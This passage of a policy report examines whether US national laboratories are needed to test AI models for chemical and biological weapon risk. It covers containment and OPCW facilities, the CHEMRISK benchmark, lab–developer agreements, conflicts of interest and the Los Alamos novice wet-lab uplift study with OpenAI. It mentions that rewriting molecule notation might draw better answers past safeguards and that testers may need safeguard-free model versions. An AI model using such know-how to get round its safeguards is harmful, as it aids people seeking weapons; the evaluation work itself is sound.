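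The 2014 auditors asked two of the three federal agencies that Los Alamos had named as likely customers whether they needed its containment space. Both said existing facilities could meet their needs, and an official at one said these were generally cheaper and that several were about as secure. Los Alamos itself had spent about $1 million over two years to have level 3 work done elsewhere. The laboratory countered that its security and DNA sequencing skill would attract customers. Although the auditors contacted only two agencies, their findings make it hard to call the space irreplaceable.

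There is no public record of anyone using a DOE level 3 laboratory to evaluate an AI model, and a hands-on trial with beginners should never need one. Romero-Severson and colleagues rank safety first among the qualities of a good test procedure, which by their standard must not use hazardous materials or create them through any likely mistake. Containment laboratories are useful to an evaluation mainly because people who have worked in them know which steps with a dangerous organism are difficult and can look for a harmless task that is difficult in the same way.

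### Chemical agents

Facilities for chemical warfare agents are much rarer. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons, sends samples to a small network of laboratories that have proved they can analyze them. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 such laboratories, four of them temporarily suspended, in 24 countries. The two American ones are a US Army laboratory and Livermore, the only DOE laboratory on the list.

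According to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, any laboratory in a country that has joined the treaty can apply. To stay designated, a laboratory needs outside accreditation and normally has to take a proficiency test at least once a year. Its last three results must be three A's, or two A's and a B. Livermore received a B in 2023 and an A in each of the next two years, which just meets this requirement.

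The designation covers the analysis of samples and does not by itself show that a laboratory makes or keeps warfare agents. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also develops methods for "safely handling and synthesizing small amounts" of them, according to its *Forensic Science Center* (2023). In an older account, the laboratory says that the State Department originally chose the center for its environmental controls, physical security and skill at analyzing minute traces of unknown materials. Searches found no similar statement from another DOE laboratory, so it is unclear whether any other may handle the agents.

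In an AI evaluation, the center's chemists could judge whether a model's advice about a warfare agent was correct. Most chemists have never worked with such agents and might miss a mistake, or take a harmless answer for a dangerous one. There is no public evidence that the center's chemists have graded a model's answers this way.

### The published test in chemistry

The closest thing to a published test of AI models on chemical weapons from a DOE laboratory is CHEMRISK, a benchmark about explosives. *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025) describes it as part of a larger effort at Argonne to judge how useful AI models are as research assistants. Livermore experts helped develop the benchmark, and two Livermore scientists co-wrote the paper.

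CHEMRISK tests how well models predict crystal density and heat of formation, two properties that matter in an explosive. Denser explosives often perform better, and heat of formation helps to indicate how much energy a compound contains and how stable it is. The developers treat both properties as proxies. A model that predicts them well might help someone choose or design an explosive, but it could equally help a chemist working on safer ones.

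The benchmark has three parts. The first tests whether a model understands chemical notation, for instance by asking it to name a molecule from SMILES, which writes a molecule's structure as a line of text. The second covers design, including predicting a molecule's properties, and the third covers synthesis, such as predicting what a reaction will produce. Some questions are multiple choice, and others ask for a free answer. The developers took the data from sources including US patents and the Cambridge Structural Database, a collection of crystal structures. People checked the quality of the data by hand.

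The paper gives preliminary scores for two OpenAI models on some of the multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Naming a molecule from its notation | Predicting a property | Predicting a reaction's product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| o1 | 100% | 100% | 60% |

The paper does not give the number of questions behind these scores. Since every score is a multiple of 20%, there may have been as few as five questions in each part. If so, o1's lead on properties comes from three questions. The sample question in the paper offers four answers, so guessing on similar questions would get about 25% right. Both models are far behind those of late 2026. The results show that the benchmark can be run, but they provide very little evidence about a current model's knowledge.

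Another experiment in the same paper gives reason for caution about any chemistry score. When the Argonne team gave GPT-4 the same molecules in different but equally valid SMILES notation, its performance generally fell, including on data sets used to predict whether a compound is toxic. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both did badly at predicting reactions, and noticeably worse when the notation changed. A low score on a risk test could therefore reflect an unfamiliar way of writing a molecule, and an attacker who wrote it differently might get a better answer.

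The public record on chemistry is therefore limited. Searches found no published study in which a DOE laboratory measured whether an AI model helps people with the steps of making a chemical weapon, on paper or in the lab. CHEMRISK has no human participants, so it cannot measure uplift. Cappello and colleagues call CHEMRISK a proof of concept and suggest that others could use the same method in other fields.

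### What the other laboratories have published

Even less has been published on biology outside Los Alamos. Searches found no biological evaluation of an AI model by Livermore, although it has the level 3 space and has been a biology laboratory since the 1960s. Searches also found no chemical or biological evaluations from Pacific Northwest, Sandia or Oak Ridge. All of these laboratories belong to the TRAINS taskforce, whose members, according to the U.S. Department of Energy, agreed to contribute "subject matter expertise, technical infrastructure, and resources". They may have contributed to tests that the government has not published.

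Oak Ridge National Laboratory opened the Center for Artificial Intelligence Security Research in 2023. The laboratory quoted a senior manager who said the center would develop ways to "observe, analyze and evaluate AI models in support of national needs". But the laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes the center's main concern as protecting AI systems from attack, such as attempts to trick a system into making a mistake. Testing whether a system can help someone make a weapon is a separate task that requires different experts.

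Argonne has published the most on testing AI models in science generally. More than 100 researchers took part in its evaluation sessions, which shows how many experts a national laboratory can bring together. The Argonne team also had an AI model summarize 125 conversations between scientists and OpenAI's o1-preview. According to the summary, o1-preview did not consistently show that it understood experimental design, including the use of control groups, but the team regards this kind of automatic summary as unproven. In Argonne's "lab-style experiments", a researcher works through a problem with a model, for example in mathematics or programming. These experiments do not test whether a beginner can handle cells or chemicals.

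### Classified information and networks

Evaluators with access to secret information could base their questions on what real weapons programs or terrorist groups found difficult, and could check a model's answers against facts that no open publication contains. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia hold a great deal of such information about nuclear weapons. The advantage is harder to judge from outside for biology and chemistry. Most of the science is public, and what remains secret presumably includes intelligence on foreign programs and on weaknesses in US defenses. This difference fits DOE's role, since it leads the government's testing only for nuclear and radiological risk.

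Working with secrets also requires a protected computer system, and often a copy of the AI model on it. According to insideHPC, Los Alamos planned in 2025 to move Venado, a supercomputer that was to run OpenAI models, to a classified network where researchers from all three NNSA laboratories could use it. A chemist at Livermore could then, in principle, question a model running at Los Alamos without anything leaving the network. However, the plan was meant to support research, and there is no public evidence that anyone has used the network to test a model for chemical or biological risk.

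Some researchers have deliberately avoided classified information. In a study by RAND (2024), red teams examined whether AI helped them plan biological attacks. RAND stressed that the work involved "no classified information or security clearances", because others had suggested that such studies needed cleared researchers. This makes the methods and results easier to publish, but the judges can compare a plan only with what is openly known, so they may misjudge one whose success depends on something secret.

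### Supercomputers

Questioning a model over the internet takes very little computing power, because the model runs on the developer's machines. A laboratory that runs the model itself needs its own large computer. It may have to run the model itself if the questions are secret, and it may want to if anybody can download and modify the model.

Argonne has published figures on how much computing such tests take, though none of the tests it measured was about weapons. The laboratory used its supercomputer Polaris to run six general benchmarks on several versions of Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models. The smallest models needed about five GPU hours, or five hours on one graphics processor, the type of chip that usually runs AI models. The largest, Llama-3.3-70B, needed 81. Eight processors could finish that in about ten hours, so a university department or a small company could have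 done the same work. Argonne also tested two older Llama models for safety, including offensive language, bias and privacy. A single safety test could take up to 24 GPU hours on the largest models.

A supercomputer becomes more useful when the model is much larger or has to attempt long tasks thousands of times. Livermore is well equipped for that. MeriTalk reported that the Department of Defense had paid for a biodefense supercomputer, inaugurated on August 1, 2024, with the same architecture as Livermore's El Capitan, which was then expected to become the world's most powerful computer. The biodefense supercomputer could presumably run large AI models, but searches found no chemical or biological evaluation that used it.

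### Which tests need a weapons laboratory

Other organizations already do much of the unclassified testing. Hong and colleagues ran their hands-on trial outside the national laboratories, and it was far larger than the one at Los Alamos, which had ten participants. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven AI agents tested at RAND could choose specialized biology software and begin to operate it, which might reduce the expertise an attacker needs. Companies also hire consultants. Amazon (2025) had Deloitte test its Nova models for biological risks and a smaller firm, Nemesys Insights, test them for radiological and nuclear risks, beginning with how people outside governments might acquire or use illicit material.

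The Los Alamos study supports the same conclusion. Its participants used standard reagents and equipment, and isolated the DNA with a kit from a commercial catalog. The most sophisticated instrument, used to check whether the bacteria had made the intended product, was a mass spectrometer, which many universities have. The authors assume that most studies of real uplift will recruit college students.

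Excellent facilities can make a test less realistic. Romero-Severson and colleagues want the equipment to match what the imagined attacker would have. A lone beginner is unlikely to have a national laboratory's instruments or a specialist nearby, so evaluators who test that beginner's chances in a well-stocked laboratory may need to remove some of these resources.

The need for a weapons laboratory depends on the test:

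| Test | What is hardest to obtain | Is a weapons laboratory necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified questions on biology or chemistry | Experts to write and grade them | No |
| Hands-on trial with a harmless task | Supervisors, time and enough volunteers | No |
| Checking a model's advice on warfare agents by experiment | Permission and facilities to handle the agents | No, but Livermore is one of very few options |
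| Classified questions on biology or chemistry | Cleared specialists and a protected network | No, but the weapons laboratories have both |
| Questions on the design of nuclear weapons | People who know the designs and may discuss them | Yes |

Evaluators would rarely need the experiments with warfare agents, since a chemist who knows the agents can usually judge a model's advice by reading it. The classified tests are more important, but a Defense Department laboratory could run some of them, as the Army laboratory on the OPCW's list has comparable chemical expertise. The NNSA laboratories are distinctive in having biologists, chemists, cleared weapons specialists and large computers within a few closely linked institutions. That should save time when a test needs all of them, because a developer would have to deliver its model to only one place. The published biology and chemistry tests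 did not need that combination.

Independence may be a better argument for the laboratories than equipment. Liu's point that federally funded centers do not depend on developers' money also applies to the laboratories. Los Alamos paid for its study from its own discretionary research fund, the Laboratory Directed Research and Development program, along with a fellowship for Romero-Severson. OpenAI provided the models and technical advice, but no money.

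## Agreements between the laboratories and AI developers

When a developer lets a laboratory use or test its model, the agreement affects who pays, who owns the results and who may publish them. Companies and laboratories usually announce these agreements in press releases and keep the contracts private, so even the legal form is often unknown. Most of the announced agreements let scientists use a model in their own research, and few cover testing whether the model is dangerous.

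### The legal forms

DOE laboratories can work with companies in many ways, including staff exchanges and paid use of large instruments. Four arrangements seem most relevant to AI models.

| Legal form | Who pays | Data and inventions | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) | Both sides contribute, but the laboratory cannot pay the company | The two sides negotiate the rights, and the government may use whatever results | DOE receives a final report, marked to show any protected data |
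| Strategic partnership project | The company pays the laboratory | Inventions generally belong to the company | Depends on the contract |
| Memorandum of understanding | Usually nobody | Usually left to later agreements | Usually left to later agreements |
| Ordinary purchase | The laboratory pays the company | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |

A CRADA is for joint research. The Department of Energy's *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements* (2026), the order that has governed these agreements since August 2026, allows a laboratory to contribute staff, facilities, equipment or intellectual property. The company may contribute the same things, or money. Berkeley Lab tells its staff that money alone is not enough, because the partner has to collaborate. A developer that gave a laboratory access to its model and helped the scientists use it would probably meet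 that condition.

The order lets the contractor that runs a laboratory approve low-risk agreements itself if DOE has already approved that type of work. DOE reviews agreements that pose a higher risk to national security or human subjects. A trial in which beginners attempt a stand-in for weapons work could raise both concerns.

A CRADA can also keep results confidential. The Department of Energy's *Laboratory Partnering* says certain data can be protected for up to five years. The 2026 order lets the partners request up to 30 years, but they must show that the information could need that long to reach the market. That would be hard to argue for a finding that a chatbot helps beginners grow a pathogen, although the order accepts national security implications as part of the justification. Trade secrets that the company brings to the agreement, such as details of how a model works, are protected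 separately.

A developer that only wants to hire a laboratory usually does so through a strategic partnership project, which Idaho National Laboratory describes as a fee-for-service contract. The laboratory may not compete with industry, so the work has to draw on people, equipment or facilities particular to it. This rule could exclude much AI testing, because consultants already test models for biological risk. A laboratory could more easily justify paid work on chemical warfare agents or classified threats.

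A memorandum of understanding sets out what two parties hope to do together. When a laboratory buys access to a model as an ordinary customer, the developer's terms may restrict how the laboratory uses it, including attempts to bypass the safeguards.

### Who supplied and paid for the Los Alamos study

The one published Los Alamos experiment came from a testing agreement with OpenAI. Neither party stated the agreement's legal form when they announced it in July 2024, and the paper does not give it either. It could have been a CRADA, since both sides contributed and the laboratory is not known to have paid OpenAI, or a simpler agreement on access to the model.

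According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, OpenAI provided the models and insights into how they work, while the laboratory provided technical expertise and designed the experiment. Romero-Severson and colleagues thank Miles Wang and Tejal Patwardhan of OpenAI for technical help. The laboratory funded the work through its internal research fund as project 20250639DI.

This arrangement gave the researchers some independence. OpenAI could not threaten to stop paying them, and none of its employees was an author. The paper also criticizes ChatGPT, reporting, for example, that in early sessions it kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. It is not known whether OpenAI saw a draft or had any right to request changes.

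OpenAI still influenced the study, which Los Alamos National Laboratory said would follow the company's Preparedness Framework for tracking dangerous capabilities. A tester that adopts a developer's framework may also adopt the developer's view of which risks matter. Los Alamos described the study's purpose as making frontier models safer, whereas OpenAI (2024) emphasized how scientists could safely use AI in the laboratory.

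Cooperation also seems to have given Los Alamos access to more than the commercial product, though the evidence is not conclusive. OpenAI planned to include a real-time voice system that it had not yet released. The early volunteers used a version with voice and video, and the paper describes its interface as less refined than those available to the public.

### OpenAI models on the Venado supercomputer

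In January 2025, six months after announcing the study, the two partners made a larger agreement, mainly about using OpenAI's models. OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to put one of its o-series reasoning models on Venado, the supercomputer that the three weapons laboratories were to share. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that OpenAI presented the deal as part of an effort to work with the new Trump administration.

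By August 2025, Venado had moved to a classified network and was running OpenAI's o3, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). Thom Mason, the laboratory's director, said this was the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security work on a government computer of this kind. The partners have not published the contract or announced its legal form or price.

Some of the intended work concerns nuclear weapons and the security of nuclear material. For this work, OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) promises a "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety consultations with OpenAI researchers who have security clearances. OpenAI does not explain who carries out the review or whether the company can refuse a use, which would give a private company some say over how weapons laboratories use its model.

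Most of the purposes OpenAI lists are scientific, such as treating disease and protecting the power grid. Two statements suggest that the work might also include testing for danger. OpenAI expected the partnership to lead to wider safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and in August the laboratory included "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats" among Venado's future uses. The laboratory's phrase could mean checking whether a model refuses dangerous requests or using AI to strengthen other defenses. Neither statement is evidence that a test has taken place.

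Even with the model on a protected network, cleared scientists may still need OpenAI's permission to probe its safeguards or to modify it.

Placing commercial models near weapons research also creates security risks. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that hackers trying to steal a company's AI secrets from a laboratory could appear to be spying on nuclear systems. The United States might then respond more forcefully than it would to ordinary commercial theft. Classified weapons systems are on isolated networks, so the concern is mainly about the less protected research systems around them.

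### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI, and put DOE in charge. On December 18 the department announced memoranda of understanding with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, along with chipmakers and cloud companies (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025).

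These are mostly agreements to discuss further work. OpenAI's provides for sharing information and coordinating activities, and leaves specific projects, for example in fusion energy, to later agreements, according to the company's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025). ExecutiveGov describes Oracle's agreement as non-binding. FedScoop reported that one signatory, Radical AI, had negotiated changes to the terms to suit its specialty.

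When it announced the memorandum, OpenAI also described its earlier work with the laboratories. At an event held across nine of them, more than 1,000 scientists tried frontier models on problems from their own fields and gave feedback on the answers. The event measured how useful the models were and helped OpenAI improve them. Of the past projects OpenAI listed, only the Los Alamos study is clearly about biological risk.

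Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it "seeks to provide" DOE researchers with its model Claude and a team of engineers, and referred to "potential future arrangements". ExecutiveGov's summary was less tentative, reporting that the company "provides AI tools and technical expertise" to researchers. The proposed biology work includes early-warning systems for pandemics and faster drug development, but not testing whether Claude could help someone make a weapon.

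The companies have since promised large contributions. In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in computing, model access, expertise and some direct funding, committed through the Genesis Mission Consortium, whose members include all 17 national laboratories. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that 11 partners committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits in October. Nvidia promised $1 billion of this and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed. By November the total for tools and computing was $2.5 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). These figures may overstate the cost to the companies, because a computing credit can cost its provider less than its list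 price.

More of the legal detail is public for research projects that DOE funds under the program. The Department of Energy's *Other Transaction Agreement for Advancing the Genesis Mission* (2026) is a sample of one flexible type of federal agreement that falls outside the ordinary procurement rules. A clause in Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* applies the laboratories' usual data rules to their own share of such projects, along with any "bridge agreement" that DOE approves under its CRADA authority. Both documents concern research funding, and neither shows that a company has submitted a model for a safety test.

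### GPT-Rosalind and Rosalind Biodefense

OpenAI's agreements on biology also mainly cover use of its models. In April 2026 the company introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model specialized for biology and drug discovery that only organizations that pass a review can use. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) requires an organization to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and limit access to approved users. In September OpenAI opened access to eligible organizations worldwide, with published prices from October 5.

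Los Alamos is working with OpenAI on using AI to design proteins and catalysts. Part of that work explores whether an AI system can alter a biological structure while preserving or improving its function. OpenAI presents the project as research toward new treatments, but the results might also help assess risk, since the same ability could in principle be used to improve something harmful.

On May 29, 2026, OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense, which sponsors access to GPT-Rosalind for vetted developers of pandemic defenses, and offered the model to selected US government and allied partners. Livermore is a partner in this effort. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes the laboratory's work as designing and evaluating potential medical countermeasures, such as drugs and vaccines. Shankar Sundaram, who directs Livermore's Bioresilience Incubator, said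 the collaboration was examining how AI could help scientists interpret data and find stronger candidates. OpenAI has not published the legal form of the arrangement or said whether Livermore pays.

In the same announcement, OpenAI names Los Alamos, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute among the outside experts and public bodies it has worked with on biosecurity. It separately mentions unnamed outside groups that test its models before release. These may include Los Alamos, but the announcement does not show that they do.

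### Anthropic, Google and xAI

Anthropic has the closest known ties to the laboratories after OpenAI. It agreed with NNSA to test whether Claude would reveal sensitive nuclear information, and the two later built a tool to detect dangerous nuclear conversations. Anthropic also supplied Claude for everyday work. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (February 2026) reported that Claude was available across Livermore and at Lawrence Berkeley.

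That month Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude because it wanted assurances against mass domestic surveillance and the use of weapons without human involvement. An NNSA spokesperson said that DOE was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Anthropic's contribution to the Genesis Mission in October suggests that its relationship with DOE survived in some form. It is unclear whether Livermore still has Claude, so the dispute about military use could have cut off the laboratory's access to a model that its scientists wanted to study.

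Searches found no public agreement in which Google, xAI or Microsoft gives a DOE laboratory a model to test for chemical or biological risk. Google and xAI have both signed Genesis Mission memoranda and testing agreements with CAISI, and a laboratory could take part in a test under the CAISI agreements. Microsoft's known role at Los Alamos is helping to install OpenAI's models.

| Agreement | Legal form made public | Main purpose |
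|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos and OpenAI, July 2024 | None | Testing for biological risk |
| OpenAI models on Venado, January 2025 | None | Use |
| DOE with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, December 2025 | Memoranda of understanding | Use |
| Claude at Livermore, reported in February 2026 | None | Use |
| Livermore and OpenAI, May 2026 | None | Use |

### The conflict of interest

Because of these ties, a laboratory may have to evaluate a model that its own scientists rely on. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) wrote in January of that year that the national laboratories regularly used OpenAI's models for "hundreds of applications". A damaging test result could harm relations with the supplier and embarrass DOE, which counts the companies' contributions among the Genesis Mission's successes. These pressures could bias an evaluation without anyone falsifying data. A team might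 choose a task that the model was unlikely to help with, or describe an unclear result more mildly than the evidence justified.

According to Wilkinson, large teams applying for a share of $293 million in Genesis Mission grants had to include private partners, and companies outnumbered national laboratories in the first awards. A laboratory that wants such a grant therefore has reason to stay on good terms with possible partners.

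The overlap at Los Alamos extends to the National Security AI Office, where Generous, one of the study's authors, worked when it came out. The office's director, Jason Pruet, had said in January 2025 that having OpenAI's models on Venado offered a chance to make contributions that had "seemed impossible just a few years ago". The study's authors acknowledged that OpenAI had provided access to ChatGPT and declared no other conflicts of interest, but their declaration does not cover the laboratory's wider dealings with the company.

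None of this shows that the study was biased, and it is not obvious which result OpenAI would have preferred. A finding that ChatGPT helps beginners do laboratory work would raise biosecurity concerns, but it would also be good publicity for the product. The reported results were consistent with some uplift, so the authors evidently did not try to make the model look useless.

A tester with no relationship to an AI developer can usually examine only the products the developer releases, and may learn little about how they work. A consultant paid by the developer gets better access but has a more direct reason to please it. A laboratory would be in much the same position under a strategic partnership project, because the developer would pay for the work and generally own any inventions. Los Alamos funded its study itself, which made the study more independent than contract work but less independent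 than a test by an institution that did not use OpenAI's products.

The argument from funding was stronger in 2024, because developers have since promised money, models and computing to a program that includes every national laboratory. But those contributions support science in general and come from several competing companies, so no laboratory has to depend on one supplier. The companies also need the laboratories. CSIS points out that developers are running short of good training data, while the laboratories have decades of scientific records and can produce new data with their simulations. A developer that punished a laboratory for an unwelcome finding could lose access to that data.

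A laboratory could reduce the conflict by using separate staff to test a model and to negotiate with its developer, and by listing its other dealings with the company in any test it publishes. The announcements do not describe such a separation of staff, although the procurement rules for these laboratories require them to stay free of conflicts of interest.

### What a developer can withhold

Under voluntary access, the developer decides which model the laboratory tests and when. It can offer an older model, or withhold a new one until it is on sale, too late for a bad result to affect the release. Even when the developer cooperates, a test can quickly become dated. The main experiment in the Los Alamos study used o1, but by the time the paper came out, Venado had been running the newer o3 for more than three months.

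The version of the model tested matters as much as the date. A public chatbot may refuse a dangerous request that the underlying model could answer, so testing it measures the model and its safeguards together. To learn what would happen if someone got around the safeguards, a laboratory needs a version without them. Romero-Severson and colleagues do not mention having one. They had little need for it to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, but a laboratory testing more sensitive questions would need one.

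A developer can also withhold information about the model, including its weights, its training data, the results of internal tests and records of how people have tried to misuse it. Without the internal test results, a laboratory may spend months on a weakness the developer has already found. S. 2938 would require developers to provide some of this information, which laboratories can currently only request.

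Specialized biology models may be the hardest to test on these terms. OpenAI requires that GPT-Rosalind be used for beneficial research, and testing how much the model could help an attacker may not qualify. OpenAI could make an exception, and may have done so privately. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, observed that the company was setting its own terms for early government access in biology after Trump had postponed an order on reviewing models before release. Trump signed Order 14409 four days later, but its tests concern hacking, so OpenAI still sets the terms for biology.

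Downloadable models are the main exception. Argonne could run Meta's Llama models on its own supercomputer without a special testing agreement. A laboratory can also modify such a model to weaken its safeguards.

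## The Los Alamos laboratory study: design and results

In July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a study in which people would carry out standard biology tasks at a laboratory bench while GPT-4o guided them by voice and camera. In the narrower study that Romero-Severson and colleagues published in December 2025, ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a wet lab tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. All ten could search the internet, and five could also type questions to ChatGPT o1. Four of the five with ChatGPT completed the procedure within two attempts, compared with three of the five without it.

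### The plan of July 2024

The partners described the participants differently. OpenAI wrote that both novices and professionals with doctorates would perform and troubleshoot a safe procedure. Los Alamos National Laboratory mentioned only experts in its matching sentence, although it justified the study by noting that nobody had assessed how such models might lower the barrier for non-experts. *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab*, the Axios article that first reported the details, described an experiment in which AI would help someone unskilled in molecular biology get *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, to produce insulin. The partners had largely settled on the task by the launch, but perhaps not on the participants.

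OpenAI listed three techniques the test might include: transformation (getting foreign DNA into a cell), cell culture (keeping cells alive and multiplying), and cell separation (usually by spinning them in a centrifuge). The researchers would use these as proxy tasks and measure how much GPT-4o improved task completion and accuracy.

The plan grew out of a written test that OpenAI had published that January. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students wrote answers on five stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy with GPT-4 was 0.88 points higher among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could easily account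 for both. The experts with GPT-4 used a special version that answered dangerous questions instead of refusing them, and the public version might have helped them less. These differences appear to be the "mild uplift" that Los Alamos credited to "the research team" in its announcement and that Axios credited to OpenAI's researchers.

Participants in that test did not have to carry out what they had written. OpenAI illustrated the gap between writing a procedure and performing it with the example of mass spectrometry, a way of identifying molecules by their mass. Someone may know that a sample needs it, and even be able to write down the steps, but still fail with a real sample. OpenAI's other reason for testing in a laboratory was that GPT-4o could process images and speech, so a beginner puzzled by a piece of equipment could point a camera at it instead of describing it in words.

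### What OpenAI said about o1 before the results

While the partners were still preparing the experiment, OpenAI had to decide whether its next models were safe to release. In September 2024 it released o1-preview, an early version of the model that the Los Alamos participants would later use. The September edition of the *o1 System Card* mentions that the company was "developing full wet lab evaluations" with the laboratory's Bioscience Division. In the meantime, it used written questions as an early indicator.

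OpenAI rated the biological risk of o1-preview as "medium" because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. It concluded that the model did not enable non-experts to create one, since that requires hands-on skills "that the models cannot replace". The company's rules barred it from releasing a model that still scored "high" after safeguards.

The Los Alamos experiment was supposed to test that claim about hands-on skills. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a post on the forum LessWrong about OpenAI's tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, objected that the company had released o1-preview before the experiment ended and without sharing any preliminary results. It then examined the three multiple-choice tests on which OpenAI had relied instead:

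- On a test of fixing faulty laboratory procedures, the final model scored 81%. Human experts with internet search had scored about 79%.
- On a test of tacit knowledge, a near-final version scored 69%, and OpenAI gave no expert score for comparison.
- On a test of planning how to copy and join pieces of DNA, a near-final version scored 39%, well below the experts' 60%.

Only the last of these shows the model clearly falling short, and according to the post, a beginner probably would not need to solve such problems alone. The post also cites an earlier set of biology questions on which novices with GPT-4o seemed to do far better than novices with the internet or GPT-4o by itself. OpenAI may have changed the questions or scoring between those tests, as the post notes. But if the pattern is real, testing a model without a person could greatly understate how much it helps a person.

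By December 2024, when it released the full o1, OpenAI had rewritten 108 of the multiple-choice troubleshooting questions as open-ended ones and given them to 19 scientists with doctorates. The December edition of OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) reports that all the models scored below the scientists' median of 42%. On tacit knowledge, however, all of them beat the median expert's score of 57%, though none reached the experts' consensus score of 80%. OpenAI repeated its statement that models could not replace hands-on skills. The new scores make that statement somewhat more plausible, but they still come from written answers.

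### Voice, video and the red button

Several of the first volunteers found the voice and video distracting, although the researchers had expected the richer instruction to help them. The model interrupted them with questions too often, some disliked its voice, and the camera was hard to position for a good view of the bench. Romero-Severson and colleagues attributed some of these problems to the unpolished interface, and they had given the volunteers only general instructions on how to use it. A finished product and an hour of practice might have led to fewer complaints.

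The model also made mistakes about the equipment. The researchers call its repeated instruction to press a nonexistent red button the "red-button problem". An experienced biologist would ignore the instruction, but a beginner cannot tell whether the model is wrong or the button is somewhere else, and may ask again and get the same answer. The camera was supposed to help with this kind of difficulty.

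*Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, argues that a confident error like this can waste hours in the lab and make unsafe improvisation more likely. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe the effect as "substantial confusion", which supports the claim about wasted time better than the claim about unsafe improvisation.

For the main comparison, the researchers switched to o1, which participants used by typing. They also encouraged participants to use deep research, a ChatGPT mode that searches the web, reads many sources and writes a report. The equipment errors became less of a problem after the switch, according to *Press the Red Button, Dave*. But the switch also removed voice and video, which had made the experiment new, so the published comparison was between typing to a chatbot and searching the web. The only evidence on voice and video comes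 from the early volunteers' experience. The researchers still believe both will probably be essential to an AI laboratory assistant.

"ChatGPT o1" does not quite describe what the participants used, because the deep research mode ran on a version of o3, a newer model, according to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025). Anyone who followed the researchers' advice therefore had help from two models, and the table of results does not separate them.

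The experiment most likely took place in the first half of 2025. OpenAI launched the mode in February, so the main trial probably took place after that, unless Los Alamos had early access. On June 18, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) referred to the work with Los Alamos in the past tense, and two weeks later the laboratory published a short summary of its findings.

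OpenAI did not report the experiment's results in that June post, but wrote that it expected its coming models to reach the "high" level in biology, at which a model could meaningfully help novices with basic training create a threat. It was preparing safeguards without waiting for further laboratory studies.

OpenAI's original plan included experts, but they do not appear in the published study, and searches found no results for them elsewhere. Their absence fits the researchers' focus on beginners working alone. An experiment with experts would instead have tested whether AI makes capable people faster or more reliable.

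### The participants and the rules

The ten participants came from a varied pool of Los Alamos employees. The researchers randomly assigned five to use only the internet and five to use the internet and ChatGPT. Random assignment prevents people who are confident with computers from choosing the AI group, but with so few participants, the groups could still differ by chance.

The researchers wanted to keep participants apart as much as possible so that nobody could copy a neighbor. Observers watched them work, both to collect data and for safety. Specialists helped participants who got stuck, which was sensible in a working laboratory but made the test easier than the situation it represents. Anyone who failed during the three days could try once more.

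The laboratory's Human Subjects Research Review Board approved the study, and all participants gave informed consent, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025). Such a board checks, among other things, that the risks to volunteers are acceptable and that volunteers know what they are agreeing to.

### The three-day task

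The researchers supplied a ready-made piece of DNA that carried the instructions for proinsulin, so nobody had to design or order any. Participants had to get it into *E. coli*, make the bacteria follow the instructions and prepare a sample in which the laboratory could look for the product. All three techniques on OpenAI's 2024 list were part of this. The work and its checks, which *Press the Red Button, Dave* summarizes, ran in roughly this order:

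| Day | Aim | What counted as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get the bacteria to take up the DNA, and spread them on a plate | Colonies grow on the plate |
| 2 | Pick colonies, grow them in liquid and switch on the proinsulin instructions | The liquid becomes cloudy enough |
| 3 | Collect the bacteria and prepare a sample | The bacteria form a pellet at the bottom of the tube |

Only some of the bacteria take up the new DNA on the first day, so the plate contains a substance, typically an antibiotic, that kills the rest. Each surviving cell multiplies overnight into a visible colony. If no colonies appear, something went wrong, but a beginner may not know what.

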